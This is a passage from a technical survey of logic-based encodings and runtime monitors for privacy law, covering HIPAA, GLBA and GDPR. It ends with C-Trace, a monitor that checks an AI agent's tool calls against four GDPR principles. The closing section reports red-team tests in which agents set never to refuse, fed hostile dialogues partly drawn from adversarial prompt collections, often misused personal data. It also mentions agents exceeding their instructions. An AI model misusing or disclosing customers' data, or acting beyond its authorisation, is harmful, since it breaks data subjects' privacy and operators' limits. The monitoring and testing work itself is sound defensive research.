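- **Correctness:** however the log grows, the longer log satisfies the original rule exactly when it satisfies the residual.
- **Minimality:** the residual asks only about predicates that come from the original rule and that the log leaves unknown.

Because `reduce` is correct, an auditor can set the original rule aside and work from the residual. That correctness depends on the assumption that logs only gain information, so an unknown may become true or false but a true may never become false. But hospitals sometimes correct their records. If Ann's consent form is found to be forged after `reduce` has run, running it again on the residual will not reveal the problem, because the residual no longer mentions consent. The auditor would have to start over from the original rule.

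Termination was the hardest to achieve. A privacy rule applies to every possible message at every moment, and there are infinitely many messages and moments, so a program that tried them all would never stop. Each "for all" must therefore begin with a guard, a condition that only finitely many cases in the log can meet. In the house rule, the guard is the description of the message in the first two lines.

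Before reading any log, the program runs a check called mode analysis to confirm that it can evaluate the guard. For each predicate, the policy's author declares which arguments must already have values and which the program can then look up. `send` needs no values in advance, because the log lists the sender, recipient and message of every `send`. `tagged` needs the message first, and the program can then look up the patient and the type of information. A guard passes if it uses `send` to find a message and then `tagged` to read its tags. If it uses `tagged` before anything has identified the message, it fails and the program rejects the rule.

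Subjective predicates cannot appear in a guard because no program can list the cases where they hold. The guard therefore has to rely on the sender's tags. If Lee forgets to tag the blood test, the residual will contain no question about the email.

Of the 84 HIPAA clauses, 81 fit these restrictions. The other three have subjective guards, so the authors treat each whole guarded formula as a single subjective predicate, which a person must judge. They also left out fixed points, so `reduce` cannot check GLBA's self-referential clause, §6802(c). They thought least fixed points might be easy to add, but greatest fixed points, which DeYoung and colleagues had chosen for this clause, could take substantial work.

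### How much is left to people, and how long it takes

The HIPAA formulas contain 881 predicates, counting each occurrence, and 578 of them (66%) are subjective. If hospitals standardized their message formats and made similar changes, the authors estimate that a program could settle 402 of these, leaving 176 (20%) for people. On that assumption, the clauses divide as follows:

| Share of a clause's predicates settled automatically | Clauses |
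|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but less than 80% | 29 |
| Some, but less than 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

Like the earlier estimates of audit effort, these counts do not reflect how often each clause comes up, and the outcome of a case can still depend on a single remaining predicate.

Even when most predicates are subjective, `reduce` saves the auditor from finding the relevant messages and matching them to the rules by hand. Datta and colleagues propose a second algorithm for deciding which of the remaining questions to investigate. It treats auditing as a repeated game against people who may break the rules, and learns from past rounds how often to inspect each kind of case, given the audit budget and the losses that violations cause.

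The team then implemented `reduce`, with two techniques for indexing the database, and ran it on simulated logs. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) reports that it was fast enough for practical use. Oh, Chun and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Audit for Broker-Based Health Information Exchange* (2014), built an audit system for networks through which hospitals share records, and generated a log of 9,644 accesses over four months. They timed only two accesses, 20 times each. `reduce` took about 42 milliseconds per access, and they estimated from these tests that a typical day's 81 accesses would take less than seven seconds, including decryption. Neither team used a hospital's real log, so the tests show the program's speed but not how many questions would be left for an auditor to answer.

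Oh and colleagues also use the residual to choose which log entries to decrypt. Their system encrypts sensitive parts of the log, and `reduce` treats encrypted entries as unknown, so the residual shows which ones the audit needs. In their example, either a bill for a visit or a bill for a medical observation would justify a doctor's access to a record. The visit bill is less sensitive, so the system decrypts it and leaves the test results encrypted. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* describes encryption schemes that allow many database queries without decrypting the log.

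The policy in that study came from federal guidance for record-sharing networks rather than from HIPAA. It requires signs of a treatment relationship, not a reason for opening the record. These signs include a registration, a referral and, in the encoded version, a bill dated within 365 days after the access. A program can look them up, so people have less to check. But a bill shows only that the patient received care. A doctor who looked through a neighbour's file in March out of curiosity, and billed her for a visit in June, could pass the check.

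### Duties that lie in the future

A log doesn't contain future events, so `reduce` treats them all as unknown. How much this matters depends on whether the duty has a deadline.

In the GLBA formula from the first section, a bank that shares a customer's data must either have already sent a notice or send one later. If the bank has sent nothing after ten years, the log still does not show a breach, because the notice could yet be sent, and the duty stays in the residual indefinitely. A regulator would presumably call this a breach sooner, but the formula contains no deadline for the program to check.

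A deadline solves this. *A Logical Method* uses the example of a rule that the records department must answer a patient's request for her own information as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at most. The patient asks for her medical record on day 3. When the auditor runs `reduce` on day 7, the residual includes the requirement that someone in the department reply by day 33. On day 11 a clerk sends her a message. The next run finds the message but leaves a person to decide whether it contains her medical record, and whether it was infeasible to reply on day 3 and on day 7. If no reply had come by day 33 and the log was complete, the program could have reported a violation without human judgment.

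The residual contains two questions about feasibility because the example's log records two moments between the request and the reply. A busy hospital's log might record thousands, and the residual would then contain a question for each, although an auditor would see them all as one question.

HIPAA requires a hospital to let a formerly unconscious patient object to her directory listing "when it becomes practicable". This duty falls between these cases, because the clause gives no date but a person can supply one. If an auditor decides that the hospital could have asked her on day 12, and the log shows that it had not asked her by then, the formula is false.

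A safety property is a rule that some bad thing must never happen, so a finite log can prove a breach. A co-safety property is a rule that some good thing must happen at least once, so a finite log can prove that it was met. Garg, Jia and Datta proved that `reduce` detects a breach of a safety property, or the fulfilment of a co-safety property, on the first run after it occurs, if the log is complete up to the present and the rule has no subjective predicates. They did not try to establish strong compliance, which requires that all later duties can still be met.

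Another way to handle an undated duty is to add a deadline. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) encodes the GLBA notice rule so that the bank must have sent the notice already or must send it within 30 days. The statute's clause gives no number of days, but the paper's program accepts only future duties with finite deadlines, so Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues had to choose one. Because of that choice, a notice sent on day 31 counts as a violation.

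### Summaries instead of rescans

When `reduce` meets a condition such as "the patient has consented at some past moment", it searches the stored log. It repeats the search for every new message, and the searches get longer as the log grows. Earlier monitors by other researchers avoid this by keeping a running summary, for example a table of all consents so far. These monitors can check the table and discard the log, but they only accept rules in which every condition about the past can be summarized.

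Some privacy rules do not meet this requirement. Suppose a bank's notice describes in general terms which companies may receive customers' data. A program may be able to tell whether the notice covers a particular disclosure, but it cannot list in advance every disclosure the notice might cover. It therefore cannot record them in a table when the notice goes out, and has to check each disclosure against the earlier notice once the disclosure occurs.

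Chowdhury and colleagues developed a way to distinguish these cases before monitoring begins. Ordinary mode analysis determines whether the program will have the information it needs to look something up. Their temporal version also checks whether that information will be available at the time of the earlier event or only later. The monitor, `précis`, builds a summary if the information is available at the time, but if it comes only later, `précis` keeps the relevant part of the log and searches it, as `reduce` does.

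They compared `précis` with a version that kept no summaries, which they describe as very similar to `reduce`, on randomly generated logs and selected clauses of the two laws:

| | HIPAA clauses | GLBA clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions about the past that allow a summary | 7 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| Speed-up over searching the log | 2.5 to 6.5 times | 1.25 to 1.5 times |

The gain was larger where more conditions allowed a summary. The team chose policies with such conditions, so other clauses might benefit less. But they kept the logs in memory, and the gain grew when the logs were on disk, where searches are slower.

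The largest summary needed 2.2 gigabytes, for a log of 13,000 events and rules that could depend on events from any earlier time. The paper calls this reasonable and suggests compression. But it also reports that memory use grows in proportion to the length of the log or to the length of the past period the rules cover, whichever is smaller. At that rate, a log of 1.3 million events would need about 220 gigabytes if the rules covered the entire past.

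`précis` runs while events are happening, but its verdicts can be delayed. It calculates the longest time that any duty in the policy could take to resolve, and judges each event only after that time has passed. If the policy is a single formula that includes a 30-day notice rule, `précis` takes 30 days to report even a disclosure that broke another rule immediately. Monitoring the clauses separately could avoid much of this delay.

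The monitor also drops the third truth value. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the log has complete information about every recorded moment, so `précis` cannot leave the purpose of Dr Lee's email undecided. Someone or something has to enter "treatment" or "not treatment" in the log before the monitor can check the email, and the monitor then treats that entry as fact.

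## The GDPR encoded by hand: a knowledge base and a log monitor

The logics for HIPAA and GLBA mostly cover messages that one party sends to another. An encoding of the GDPR also has to cover how organisations collect, use and delete data, and how they respond to requests from people about their own records. A team from the universities of Luxembourg and Bologna encoded a large part of the regulation but had no program that could apply the result. Three researchers in Copenhagen and Zurich encoded only a handful of duties, but checked a real organisation's log against them.

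### Three kinds of rule

The Luxembourg project was called DAPRECO, for "data protection regulation compliance". Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini (2020), in *The DAPRECO knowledge base*, describe its main product, a collection of 966 formulas that Robaldo wrote in about four months:

| Kind of rule | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Given x, y is obligatory | 271 |
| Permission | Given x, y is permitted | 76 |
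| Constitutive rule | x counts as y | 619 |

If the facts match the first half of a formula, the second half follows. A program would apply the formulas in two stages. It would first use the constitutive rules to derive legal facts from ordinary ones, for example "this processing is lawful" from "Ann agreed to this". It would then apply the obligations and permissions to the legal facts.

This framework, input/output logic, treats obligations as rules that people can follow or break, not as statements that are true or false. It can therefore still give sensible answers after someone has broken a rule. *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic*, a longer account of the project by Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues, gives the example of a cottage that must not have a fence or a dog, but must have a fence and a warning sign if it has a dog. Once there is a dog, the logic sets the broken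 rule aside and returns the duty to put up the fence and the sign. The GDPR's duty to give reasons for a late breach report has the same structure.

DAPRECO uses a "reified" version of the logic, which gives every event or state its own name so that other formulas can refer to it. This helps when one obligation depends on another. Under Article 17(2), for example, a company that has published someone's data and is obliged to erase it must also take reasonable steps to tell other companies that hold copies. To express such links, DAPRECO pairs every obligation and permission with a constitutive rule recording that somebody is now obliged or permitted to do something. If each has one such companion, the companions make up 347 of the 619 constitutive rules, so the total of 966 rules overstates the amount of separate legal content.

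The formulas cover the duties of controllers and processors. They leave out some provisions, including Articles 51 to 76, which set up the supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Board.

DAPRECO builds on two earlier pieces of work. The first is a marked-up text of the GDPR in which every paragraph has an identifier. The second is PrOnto, the Privacy Ontology, a structured vocabulary of data protection concepts, such as "controller", "consent" and "purpose", and the relations between them. PrOnto gives each act of processing a "lawfulness" attribute, for example, and the DAPRECO formulas add the conditions that make processing lawful. The team stored the formulas in LegalRuleML, an XML format for legal rules, and linked each one to its GDPR paragraph and to the PrOnto concepts it uses, so a reviewer can start from a concept and find every obligation that mentions it.

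### Consent, and a child's consent

DAPRECO encodes the duty to process data lawfully, from Article 5(1)(a), as an obligation, and the ground of consent, from Article 6(1)(a), as a constitutive rule. Without its time and event variables, the constitutive rule reads:

```
( DataSubject(w) ∧ PersonalData(z, w) ∧ Controller(y, z)
  ∧ Processor(x) ∧ nominates(y, x)
  ∧ PersonalDataProcessing(e, x, z) ∧ isBasedOn(e, purpose)
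  ∧ GiveConsent(w, c) ∧ AuthorizedBy(purpose, c)
  ∧ naf( exceptionCha2Art8Par1(e) ),

  lawfulness(e) )   ∈ C
```

If `w` has given a consent `c` that covers the purpose, the processing `e` counts as lawful. The last letter means the formula belongs to C, the set of constitutive rules.

The condition beginning with `naf`, short for "negation as failure", handles an exception. Under Article 8(1), a child under 16 cannot validly consent alone when a company offers an online service directly to children, although member states may lower the age to as little as 13. A separate constitutive rule derives the exception if the person is under 16, which blocks the conclusion that the processing is lawful. The `naf` condition is true whenever the program cannot derive the exception, either because the exception is false or because nobody knows whether it applies. If a company never asks its users'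 ages, the program cannot derive that any of them is a child, so it accepts everyone's consent.

The encoded exception is also broader than the law. The rule that both papers print has no condition about online services, so it would also invalidate a 15-year-old's consent on a paper form at a sports club. The main rule is too narrow, because it applies only if the controller has nominated a processor, and many companies process data themselves. Unless the person describing such a company listed it as its own processor, neither this rule nor the obligation to process lawfully would apply to it.

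National variations complicate the rules further. If a country sets the age of consent at 14, the longer paper adds a rule that sets the age to 14 and switches off the general rule that sets it to 16. The rule added in the 2020 paper doesn't switch off the general rule, so the age in that country is both 14 and 16. Running the rules as a program with a 15-year-old as input would have exposed this contradiction.

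### Rival readings of one term

DAPRECO can store several interpretations of the same provision. Article 33(2) requires a processor to notify the controller of a "personal data breach", while an international security standard for cloud services requires notice of any unauthorized access. If every unauthorized access counts as a breach, a company that follows the standard also satisfies the article. DAPRECO encodes that interpretation of "breach" as a constitutive rule with an extra condition, `assumption`, which holds unless another rule negates it.

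Robaldo and colleagues then made up three court decisions to show how the mechanism works. The Italian court accepts the equation. The Spanish court rejects it, because a breach also needs a failure of security that caused the access. The French court accepts it except when the access was part of a security test. DAPRECO records each decision as a rule about `assumption`, and the LegalRuleML tag "Alternatives" marks the three as mutually exclusive. As Robaldo and colleagues point out, the encoding of the Spanish decision includes the rejection but not the court's own test for a breach.

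A company's lawyer can see from this that the question is disputed and which side each authority takes. But someone has to choose one of the alternatives before a program can decide whether a particular processor broke the law.

As future work, the team wanted many lawyers, data protection officers and security managers to judge the formulas through online questionnaires that would hide the logical notation. They noted that no established method existed for evaluating such detailed encodings. Hublet, Basin and Krstić report in *Enforcing the GDPR* that the DAPRECO team has validated its formalization with legal experts, but they give no figures. An expert who reads a paraphrase can confirm a rule's intended meaning but may not notice that the formula lacks a condition.

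### What it took to run DAPRECO

In 2020 DAPRECO had no inference engine to derive conclusions from its rules. Robaldo and colleagues had also not worked out how much computation their version of input/output logic needs. Even simple forms of the logic can be too slow in the worst case, though the team expected that restricting the vocabulary's definitions would keep the computation manageable.

In the longer paper, a violation occurs when a fact contradicts an obligation. But the consent rule, like a rule about any other legal ground, can only conclude that processing is lawful. If a company has no legal ground, the program fails to derive "lawful". To report a violation, it needs a further step that concludes "unlawful" when no ground is found.

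*Facilitation of GDPR Compliance and Automation of Enforcement* (Frank, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, presents a converter from DAPRECO's format to SHACL, a web standard for checking whether data meets stated conditions. Existing SHACL software can then check data against the converted rules, provided it can handle the database queries they contain. To convert the formulas, Frank had to deal with predicates that they use inconsistently and vocabularies that they refer to but that nobody had defined.

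The converter supplies only the rules, so a company or a regulator must still describe the company's practices in terms the rules can use. Frank recommends starting from the internal records of processing that Article 30 requires, because public privacy policies may omit confidential details. The company writes those records itself, so checking them against the rules shows only whether the practices it describes are lawful. A company that secretly sells its customer list would pass if its records left out the sales.

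*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier GDPR encodings as largely manual and expert-driven, and uses language models to draft rules instead. A later section examines this approach.

### Duties that a log can show

Arfelt, Basin and Debois began with the log rather than the legal text. They asked which articles require somebody to take an observable action in response to another observable action. Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR*, published in 2019, sort the regulation's 99 articles accordingly and exclude most of them:

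| Excluded provisions | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1–4, 6(2–4), 23, 51–84, 92–99 | They concern governments, authorities and courts, and not whether one organisation complies |
| 24–29, 31–50, 85–91 | They regulate the organisation itself, such as its security or its data protection officer |
| 5(1)(a), (b), (d) and (f), 5(2), 7(1), (2) and (4), 8, 10–12, 13(3–4), 14, 16, 19, 20, 22, 30 | They require somebody to interpret content, or do not directly describe system actions |

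Some of these choices are debatable. The duty to report a data breach within 72 hours has a clear trigger and deadline, but it is in the second row because breaches are too rare to need automated checks. Article 9, on sensitive data such as health records, is not in these lists or among the encoded articles.

For the remaining duties they used metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), in which "metric" means that the formulas can measure time, as in "within 30 days". An existing program called MonPoly reads a log and an MFOTL formula and reports each moment at which the log violates the formula. With simpler names for its predicates, their formula for the right to withdraw consent, in Article 7(3), is:

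```
use(item, class, person)
→ (at some past moment) legal_ground(person, class)
  ∨ ( ¬revoke(person, class) SINCE consent(person, class) )
```

Here `class` is a kind of information, such as "telephone number", and `item` is one particular number. An organisation may use the item only if the person has consented and not since withdrawn consent, or if the organisation has at some time claimed another legal ground for that class of data. If Ann consents in March and withdraws in May, and the company uses her number in June without having claimed another ground, MonPoly reports the June entry.

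The formula is easy to check partly because it leaves things out. Article 6(1)(a) requires consent "for one or more specific purposes", but the predicate `consent` has no argument for a purpose. If Ann gives her number for a delivery, the company can use it for advertising without violating the formula. The formula also accepts a legal ground that held "at some past moment", so grounds never expire, and a contract that ended ten years ago still justifies using her data.

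Researchers also disagree about whether an organisation may keep using someone's data after they withdraw consent. Robol, Breaux and colleagues (2022), in *Consent verification monitoring*, hold that it may if it collected the data before the withdrawal, while Arfelt's formula forbids any further use without another legal ground. Article 7(3) protects processing that took place before the withdrawal, which fits Arfelt's stricter formula better. A company whose monitor followed the looser reading would pass its own checks even when it used data in ways that Arfelt's formula forbids.

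MonPoly can check nine of the eleven published formulas. The other two cover storage limitation and data minimisation. The storage limitation formula requires organisations to delete the data they collect "eventually". Because this sets no deadline, a log cannot show a breach, as with GLBA's undated notice duty. The data minimisation formula has the same problem, since it requires organisations to eventually use everything they collect. It is also too strict, because an airline may rightly ask for an emergency contact and will almost always delete it unused.

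### A foundation's grant applications

The team tested the formulas on a log from the Dreyer Foundation, which gives grants for work that develops the legal and architectural professions. The log contains 12,151 events from 587 applications between December 2013 and June 2015. The events have titles such as "Application received", "Lawyer review" and "Payout", and none is called "use" or "consent".

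Arfelt and colleagues therefore wrote a table that translates log entries into the predicates of their formulas:

| Log entry | Translation |
|---|---|
| Application received | The applicant consents to use of the application |
| Review | The foundation uses the application |
| Approve | The foundation has a legal ground to use the account number |
| Retract application | The applicant requests deletion of the application |
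| Notify (rejected) | The foundation deletes the application |
| Complete | The foundation deletes the application and the account number |

A short program applied the table to the whole log, and MonPoly then processed the result almost instantly. It found 17 violations:

- **Seven uses of an account number without a legal ground.** Applicants had supplied the number before the foundation approved their grants.
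- **One payment without a recorded approval.** Again there was no legal ground for using the account number.
- **Eight retracted applications that the foundation never deleted.**
- **One use after deletion.** The foundation recorded a final payment after marking the application as complete.

The foundation did not have to comply with the GDPR, because the log predates it. Arfelt and colleagues consider the late payment record a trivial mistake and the failure to delete retracted applications a definite violation. They also say that, by the letter of the GDPR, there were no false positives.

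The seven early account numbers count as violations only because the table has a legal ground begin with approval. Article 6(1)(b) also allows processing for steps that a person requests before entering into a contract, and a lawyer might argue that this covers an applicant who sends bank details early. MonPoly would still report a violation because the table fixes when the legal ground begins.

The table also limits which violations the program can find. It translates "Notify (rejected)" as a deletion because the foundation is supposed to delete an application after telling the applicant it was rejected. If the staff sent the letter but kept the file, the translated log would still show a deletion. The translation for consent is much better justified, since nobody could submit the application form without ticking the consent box.

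The test seems to have left out the formula for the right to object, in Article 21(1). As published, the formula requires every use of data to follow a claimed legal ground other than consent. The foundation's reviewers relied on consent alone when they read applications, so the formula would have flagged every review, but the results include no such violations.

### From reporting violations to preventing them

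A monitor in this sense reports that an organisation has used data unlawfully. An enforcer sits inside the running system and changes what happens, so that the unlawful use does not take place. Some monitors for AI agents do this as well, by blocking a tool call. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, studied which MFOTL rules a program can enforce if it can suppress some actions and cause others. In 2023 they applied the theory to the GDPR and sorted events into three groups:

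| What the enforcer can do | Events |
|---|---|
| Block them | The application uses data |
| Cause them | The application gives a person access to data, erases it, corrects it, or tells another company about an erasure |
| Only observe them | A person consents, withdraws consent, objects or makes a request; the application collects or shares data, or claims a legal ground |

The enforcer must be able to prevent violations of every rule by blocking or causing actions. For example, it can block the use of Ann's data if she has withdrawn her consent, and it can erase the data if she has asked for erasure. Consent must remain an event that the enforcer cannot cause, because otherwise it could make any use lawful by writing a consent into the log.

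Arfelt's rule for the erasure deadline checks whether a deletion follows within 30 days of the request. An enforcer has to act before the deadline passes, so Hublet and colleagues rewrote the rule to depend only on past events. If Ann requested erasure a set number of days ago, anywhere from 0 to 30, and the application has not yet erased her data, the enforcer erases it now. They think immediate erasure may be closest to the law's phrase "without undue delay", but leave the number of days open.

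They also replaced the hand-made translation table. Their system attaches a tag to each piece of data that someone enters, and the tag follows the data through every calculation. The system records a use whenever the application shows or sends anything the data has influenced, including derived results that an ordinary log could easily miss.

People still supply several of the facts. Developers label each output with a purpose, such as "service" or "marketing", and a doctor who enters a patient's details must specify which patient they belong to. An application can claim a legal ground with a single instruction. The system records the claim without checking it because, according to the paper, no program could. A company that claimed a ground for everything would avoid the consent rule until people objected.

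Hublet and colleagues corrected two of Arfelt's formulas. The old rules did not require the person who consented to be the one whose data the organisation had collected, so one user's consent could justify using another's data. The old rule on objections let a company cancel an objection by claiming the same legal ground again, much as a second notice cancels an earlier objection in the GLBA encoding. The new rule blocks all further use once a person has objected to a claimed ground. This is too strict, because the block remains even if the person later consents or the company shows the compelling grounds that Article 21 accepts.

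The team rebuilt three web applications on this system: a microblog, a conference manager and a health record manager. The code developers had to add for privacy made up less than 10% of each application. Ordinary tasks, such as showing one patient's record or posting a message, took less than 75 milliseconds in total, a delay users would hardly notice. This was up to about ten times as long as without privacy controls. The system spent 70% to 90% of the time waiting for the enforcer's decisions.

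As of May 2023, 66% of the violations in a public database of GDPR fines involved articles that the system covers at least in part. The paper gives this as a rough upper estimate. For instance, the 66% would include a company fined for relying on an invalid legal ground, although the system accepts a company's claim to have a legal ground without checking it.

### Broad rules and working rules

| | DAPRECO | Arfelt and colleagues | Hublet and colleagues |
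|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 966 formulas on the duties of controllers and processors | 11 formulas, 9 of which a program can check | 7 formulas, each describing a violation |
| Execution | None in 2020; Frank later wrote a converter | Checked one organisation's log | Blocks and causes actions in three applications |
| Source of the facts | A description of the company's practices | A hand-made translation of log entries | Tagged data, plus labels and claims from developers and users |

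Suppose a 12-year-old ticks a consent box in an online game. Arfelt and colleagues excluded Article 8, and Hublet and colleagues do not cover it either, so both systems would record the consent and let the company use the child's data. DAPRECO has a rule that makes this consent insufficient without a parent's, but the rule works only if somebody has entered the child's age and a program is available to apply it. Adding the age limit to a working monitor would take one more predicate and, much harder to get, a reliable way to find out how old users are.

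*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) criticises earlier encodings, including those by Arfelt's and Hublet's teams, for covering small portions of the law and often relying on ad hoc interpretations made for one application. The Dreyer table is one such interpretation; another organisation could reuse the formulas but would have to write its own table. The DAPRECO team wrote rules general enough for any company but had little chance to discover their errors. Frank found the undefined vocabularies only when converting the rules for use, and Hublet and colleagues found the fault in the objection rule while rewriting it so that a program could enforce it.

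## Checking an AI agent's tool calls against four GDPR principles

Arfelt's team could translate the Dreyer Foundation's log with a short table because its entries had a small set of fixed titles. An AI agent's record is messier because a customer types a request in ordinary language, and a language model decides which tool to call, what data to put in the call and what to write back. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, which monitors such agents for compliance with four GDPR principles: consent (Articles 6 and 7), purpose limitation (Article 5(1)(b)), data minimisation (Article 5(1)(c)) and the right to erasure (Article 17). Kahani and colleagues reuse existing logical tools and regard converting a conversation into a checkable trace as their main contribution.

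### From a conversation to a labelled trace

C-Trace sits between the agent and its tools and records six kinds of event: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasures. It labels each event with the categories of personal data it contains, such as email address or date of birth, and the purposes it serves, such as support or marketing.

A program called the category extractor searches messages and tool-call arguments for data categories. Purposes come mainly from a table in which the deployer assigns each tool to a purpose, and C-Trace adds any others named in the user's request. Consent events come only from the application's own consent mechanism, such as a tick box, so a customer cannot create one by typing that she has agreed. The paper is less exact about erasures. C-Trace records one when a user makes "a clear Art. 17 deletion request", which requires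 some way of deciding which requests are clear.

The running example is Shopper, a customer-service agent adapted from a demonstration that OpenAI published with its Swarm toolkit. Its deployer supplies this policy:

| Purpose | Tools | Data listed as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Support | `lookup_customer`, `refund_item`, `notify_customer` | Email, order number |
| Sales | `order_item` | Email, order number |
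| Marketing | `send_marketing_email` | Email |

### The four formulas at work in a shop

Suppose Ann asks for a refund. The agent calls `lookup_customer` with her email address and order number, then `refund_item`. The lookup has the purpose "support" and complies with all four formulas.

The consent formula, with the paper's symbols partly written out, is:

```
for every event e, category c in cats(e) and purpose u in purposes(e):
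    processes(e, c) ∧ u ∉ LegInt
→ (at some earlier moment) Consent(·, u, yes)
```

An event may use personal data for a purpose only if the trace contains an earlier consent to that purpose or the purpose is on the list `LegInt`. This list contains the purposes for which the company relies on its legitimate interests, another of the grounds in Article 6. Support is on the list, so Ann's refund needs no consent. Suppose she then writes that she agreed to marketing yesterday, and the agent calls `send_marketing_email`. Marketing is not on the list and the trace contains no consent to it, so C-Trace blocks the call. If Ann did agree on the shop's website, this is a false alarm, which the shop can avoid by copying its stored consents into each new trace.

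Purpose limitation has the simplest formula:

```
for every event e and purpose u in purposes(e):   u ∈ Declared
```

Every purpose must be one that the policy declares. If a user asks the agent to export her email and home address to an analytics system, the call gets the purpose "analytics". Shopper's policy declares only support, sales and marketing, so C-Trace blocks the export.

The data minimisation formula applies only to tool calls:

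```
for every tool call e:
    cats(e) ⊆ union of necessary(u) for all u in purposes(e)
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". Every category of data in a call must be on the necessary list for at least one of the call's purposes. If the agent adds Ann's date of birth and government ID number to the lookup, C-Trace reports both because neither is on the support list. The deployer can also have C-Trace remove the extra fields and check the call again.

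The fourth formula covers erasure:

```
for all events ei and ej, with j > i:
    ei = Erasure(·, s) → ¬discloses(ej, s)
```

Here `s` identifies a person, for example by email address. Once Ann has had her data erased, no later event may disclose her identifier. If she then asks for her details, C-Trace blocks any agent reply that includes her email address.

None of the four formulas requires anyone to do something later, so a program can judge them from past events without waiting for a notice or a deadline. C-Trace can therefore stop a violation before it happens.

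### A trace that passes but breaks the law

The consent formula has two gaps. Consider this trace, in a shop that relies on consent for its marketing:

| Event | Result under the four formulas | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann consents to marketing | Permitted | Lawful |
| 2. Ann withdraws her consent | Permitted | Lawful |
| 3. The agent sends Ann a marketing email | Permitted | Unlawful, because she has withdrawn |
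| 4. The agent sends Ben a marketing email | Permitted | Unlawful, because he never consented |

Both emails satisfy the first formula, which requires only an earlier consent to marketing. The other three formulas also hold because marketing is a declared purpose, the calls contain only an email address, and nobody has asked for erasure. But under *Article 7 Conditions for consent*, people may withdraw consent at any time. The company must also be able to show that the person whose data it processes has consented, so Ann's consent does not cover Ben.

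A consent event has three fields. The first presumably identifies who consented, but the formula has a dot there, which in the paper means any value is accepted. The third records whether the answer was yes, so an application could log a withdrawal as a "no". The withdrawal would not affect the check, because the formula requires only an earlier "yes".

Elsewhere in the paper, Kahani and colleagues describe no withdrawal event and name no code repository, so readers cannot check whether their program has conditions that the printed formula lacks. The formula's failure to name the person may do little harm when each session serves one customer, but an agent that works for hospital staff can handle many patients' data in a session. Arfelt's team had already published a short fix in their formula for Article 7(3), which names the person and uses "since" to require that the consent still stands.

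*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a different consent rule, in which consent covers one particular item and expires after 24 units of time. Consent given at time 0 therefore covers an export at time 12 but not one at time 48. The expiry limits how long an outdated consent can permit exports, but this rule also has no condition for withdrawal. If the person withdrew consent at time 1, the export at time 12 would still pass.

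The other formulas also differ from the law. Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, but C-Trace treats data as necessary if it is on the deployer's list. A shop that added government ID numbers to its support list could collect them with every refund without triggering an alarm. Even a list limited to necessary data is coarse, because it covers every task within a purpose. An agent that needs only an order number to find a delivery date can also include the email address, because another support task needs it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that exceed their instructions, instead counts a violation when an agent accesses data clearly beyond what the task requires. That is closer to the article, but someone has to judge what each task requires.

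The rule is even looser when a call has two purposes. If Ann has consented to marketing and her request also mentions support, C-Trace may label the marketing email with both purposes. The email is then allowed to include her order number, which the marketing list does not permit.

Article 5(1)(b) forbids further use of data for purposes incompatible with those for which the organisation collected it. The C-Trace formula does not compare the new purpose with the original one. It lets a shop use data from a refund for sales if sales is a declared purpose and the consent rule is satisfied. It also blocks any undeclared purpose, even if a lawyer would call it compatible. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) pointed out that checks of this kind need a precise definition of "purpose" and a way to compare the stated purpose with what the program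 really does. C-Trace defines purposes through labels but does not check whether the labels are accurate.

The erasure formula does not require deletion. A shop could keep Ann's whole record and comply, as long as its agent never disclosed her identifier. If the identifier is her email address, a reply that gives only her street address also passes. But the formula would block a message confirming that the shop has deleted the account of ann@example.com.

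The largest gap in these checks is in the agent's ordinary replies. According to the paper's introduction, a reply that repeats a stored address is a disclosure that needs a lawful basis. But the data minimisation formula covers only tool calls, and the consent and purpose formulas apply only to events with a purpose label. In the paper's example, a user message containing an email address has no such label. If the agent's replies have none either, the agent could give Ann Ben's address without violating any of the four formulas, provided Ben had not asked for erasure.

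### Tests on agents that never refuse

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: Shopper, an airline assistant, a medical records agent called MedAgent, and FinAssist, which checks the identity of new bank customers. All four ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

The researchers made the agents carry out every request. They wanted to measure the protection the monitor gives by itself, because an update can remove a model's refusals. They also gave the agents tools that accept sensitive fields, so an improper request could succeed if nothing stopped it.

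Each agent went through 400 hostile dialogues, 100 for each principle. Half came from a program that reworded a few basic requests in different styles, and the other half combined text from public collections of adversarial prompts with a request to use one of the agent's tools. Without a monitor, the agents committed the intended violation in this many dialogues out of 100:

| Agent | Consent | Purpose limitation | Data minimisation | Erasure |
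|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper | 100 | 59 | 90 | 50 |
| Airline | 68 | 49 | 89 | 32 |
| MedAgent | 50 | 73 | 85 | 40 |
| FinAssist | 100 | 58 | 42 | 48 |

With C-Trace and perfect labels, every figure fell to zero. C-Trace also raised no false alarms in 100 harmless dialogues per agent, including 50 in which the user volunteered sensitive data or made a legitimate request that looked suspicious.

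Filters that examine each message separately did much worse. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data, caught many attempts to collect too much data but missed nearly all the consent violations. An email address in a marketing message looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed to receive the message. A keyword filter stopped almost every harmless FinAssist dialogue, because a bank legitimately needs the ID numbers and birth dates that the filter blocks.

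The perfect score follows from the design of the test. A separate program, called the oracle, decided whether each attack had succeeded. For consent, the oracle checks whether the agent called a marketing tool without earlier consent to marketing. This is nearly the same condition as the consent formula, and with perfect labels the oracle and the monitor apply it to the same facts. The monitor therefore blocks any call that the oracle would count as a violation. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that detection is complete "by construction" in this setting and that the result is no guarantee for real use.

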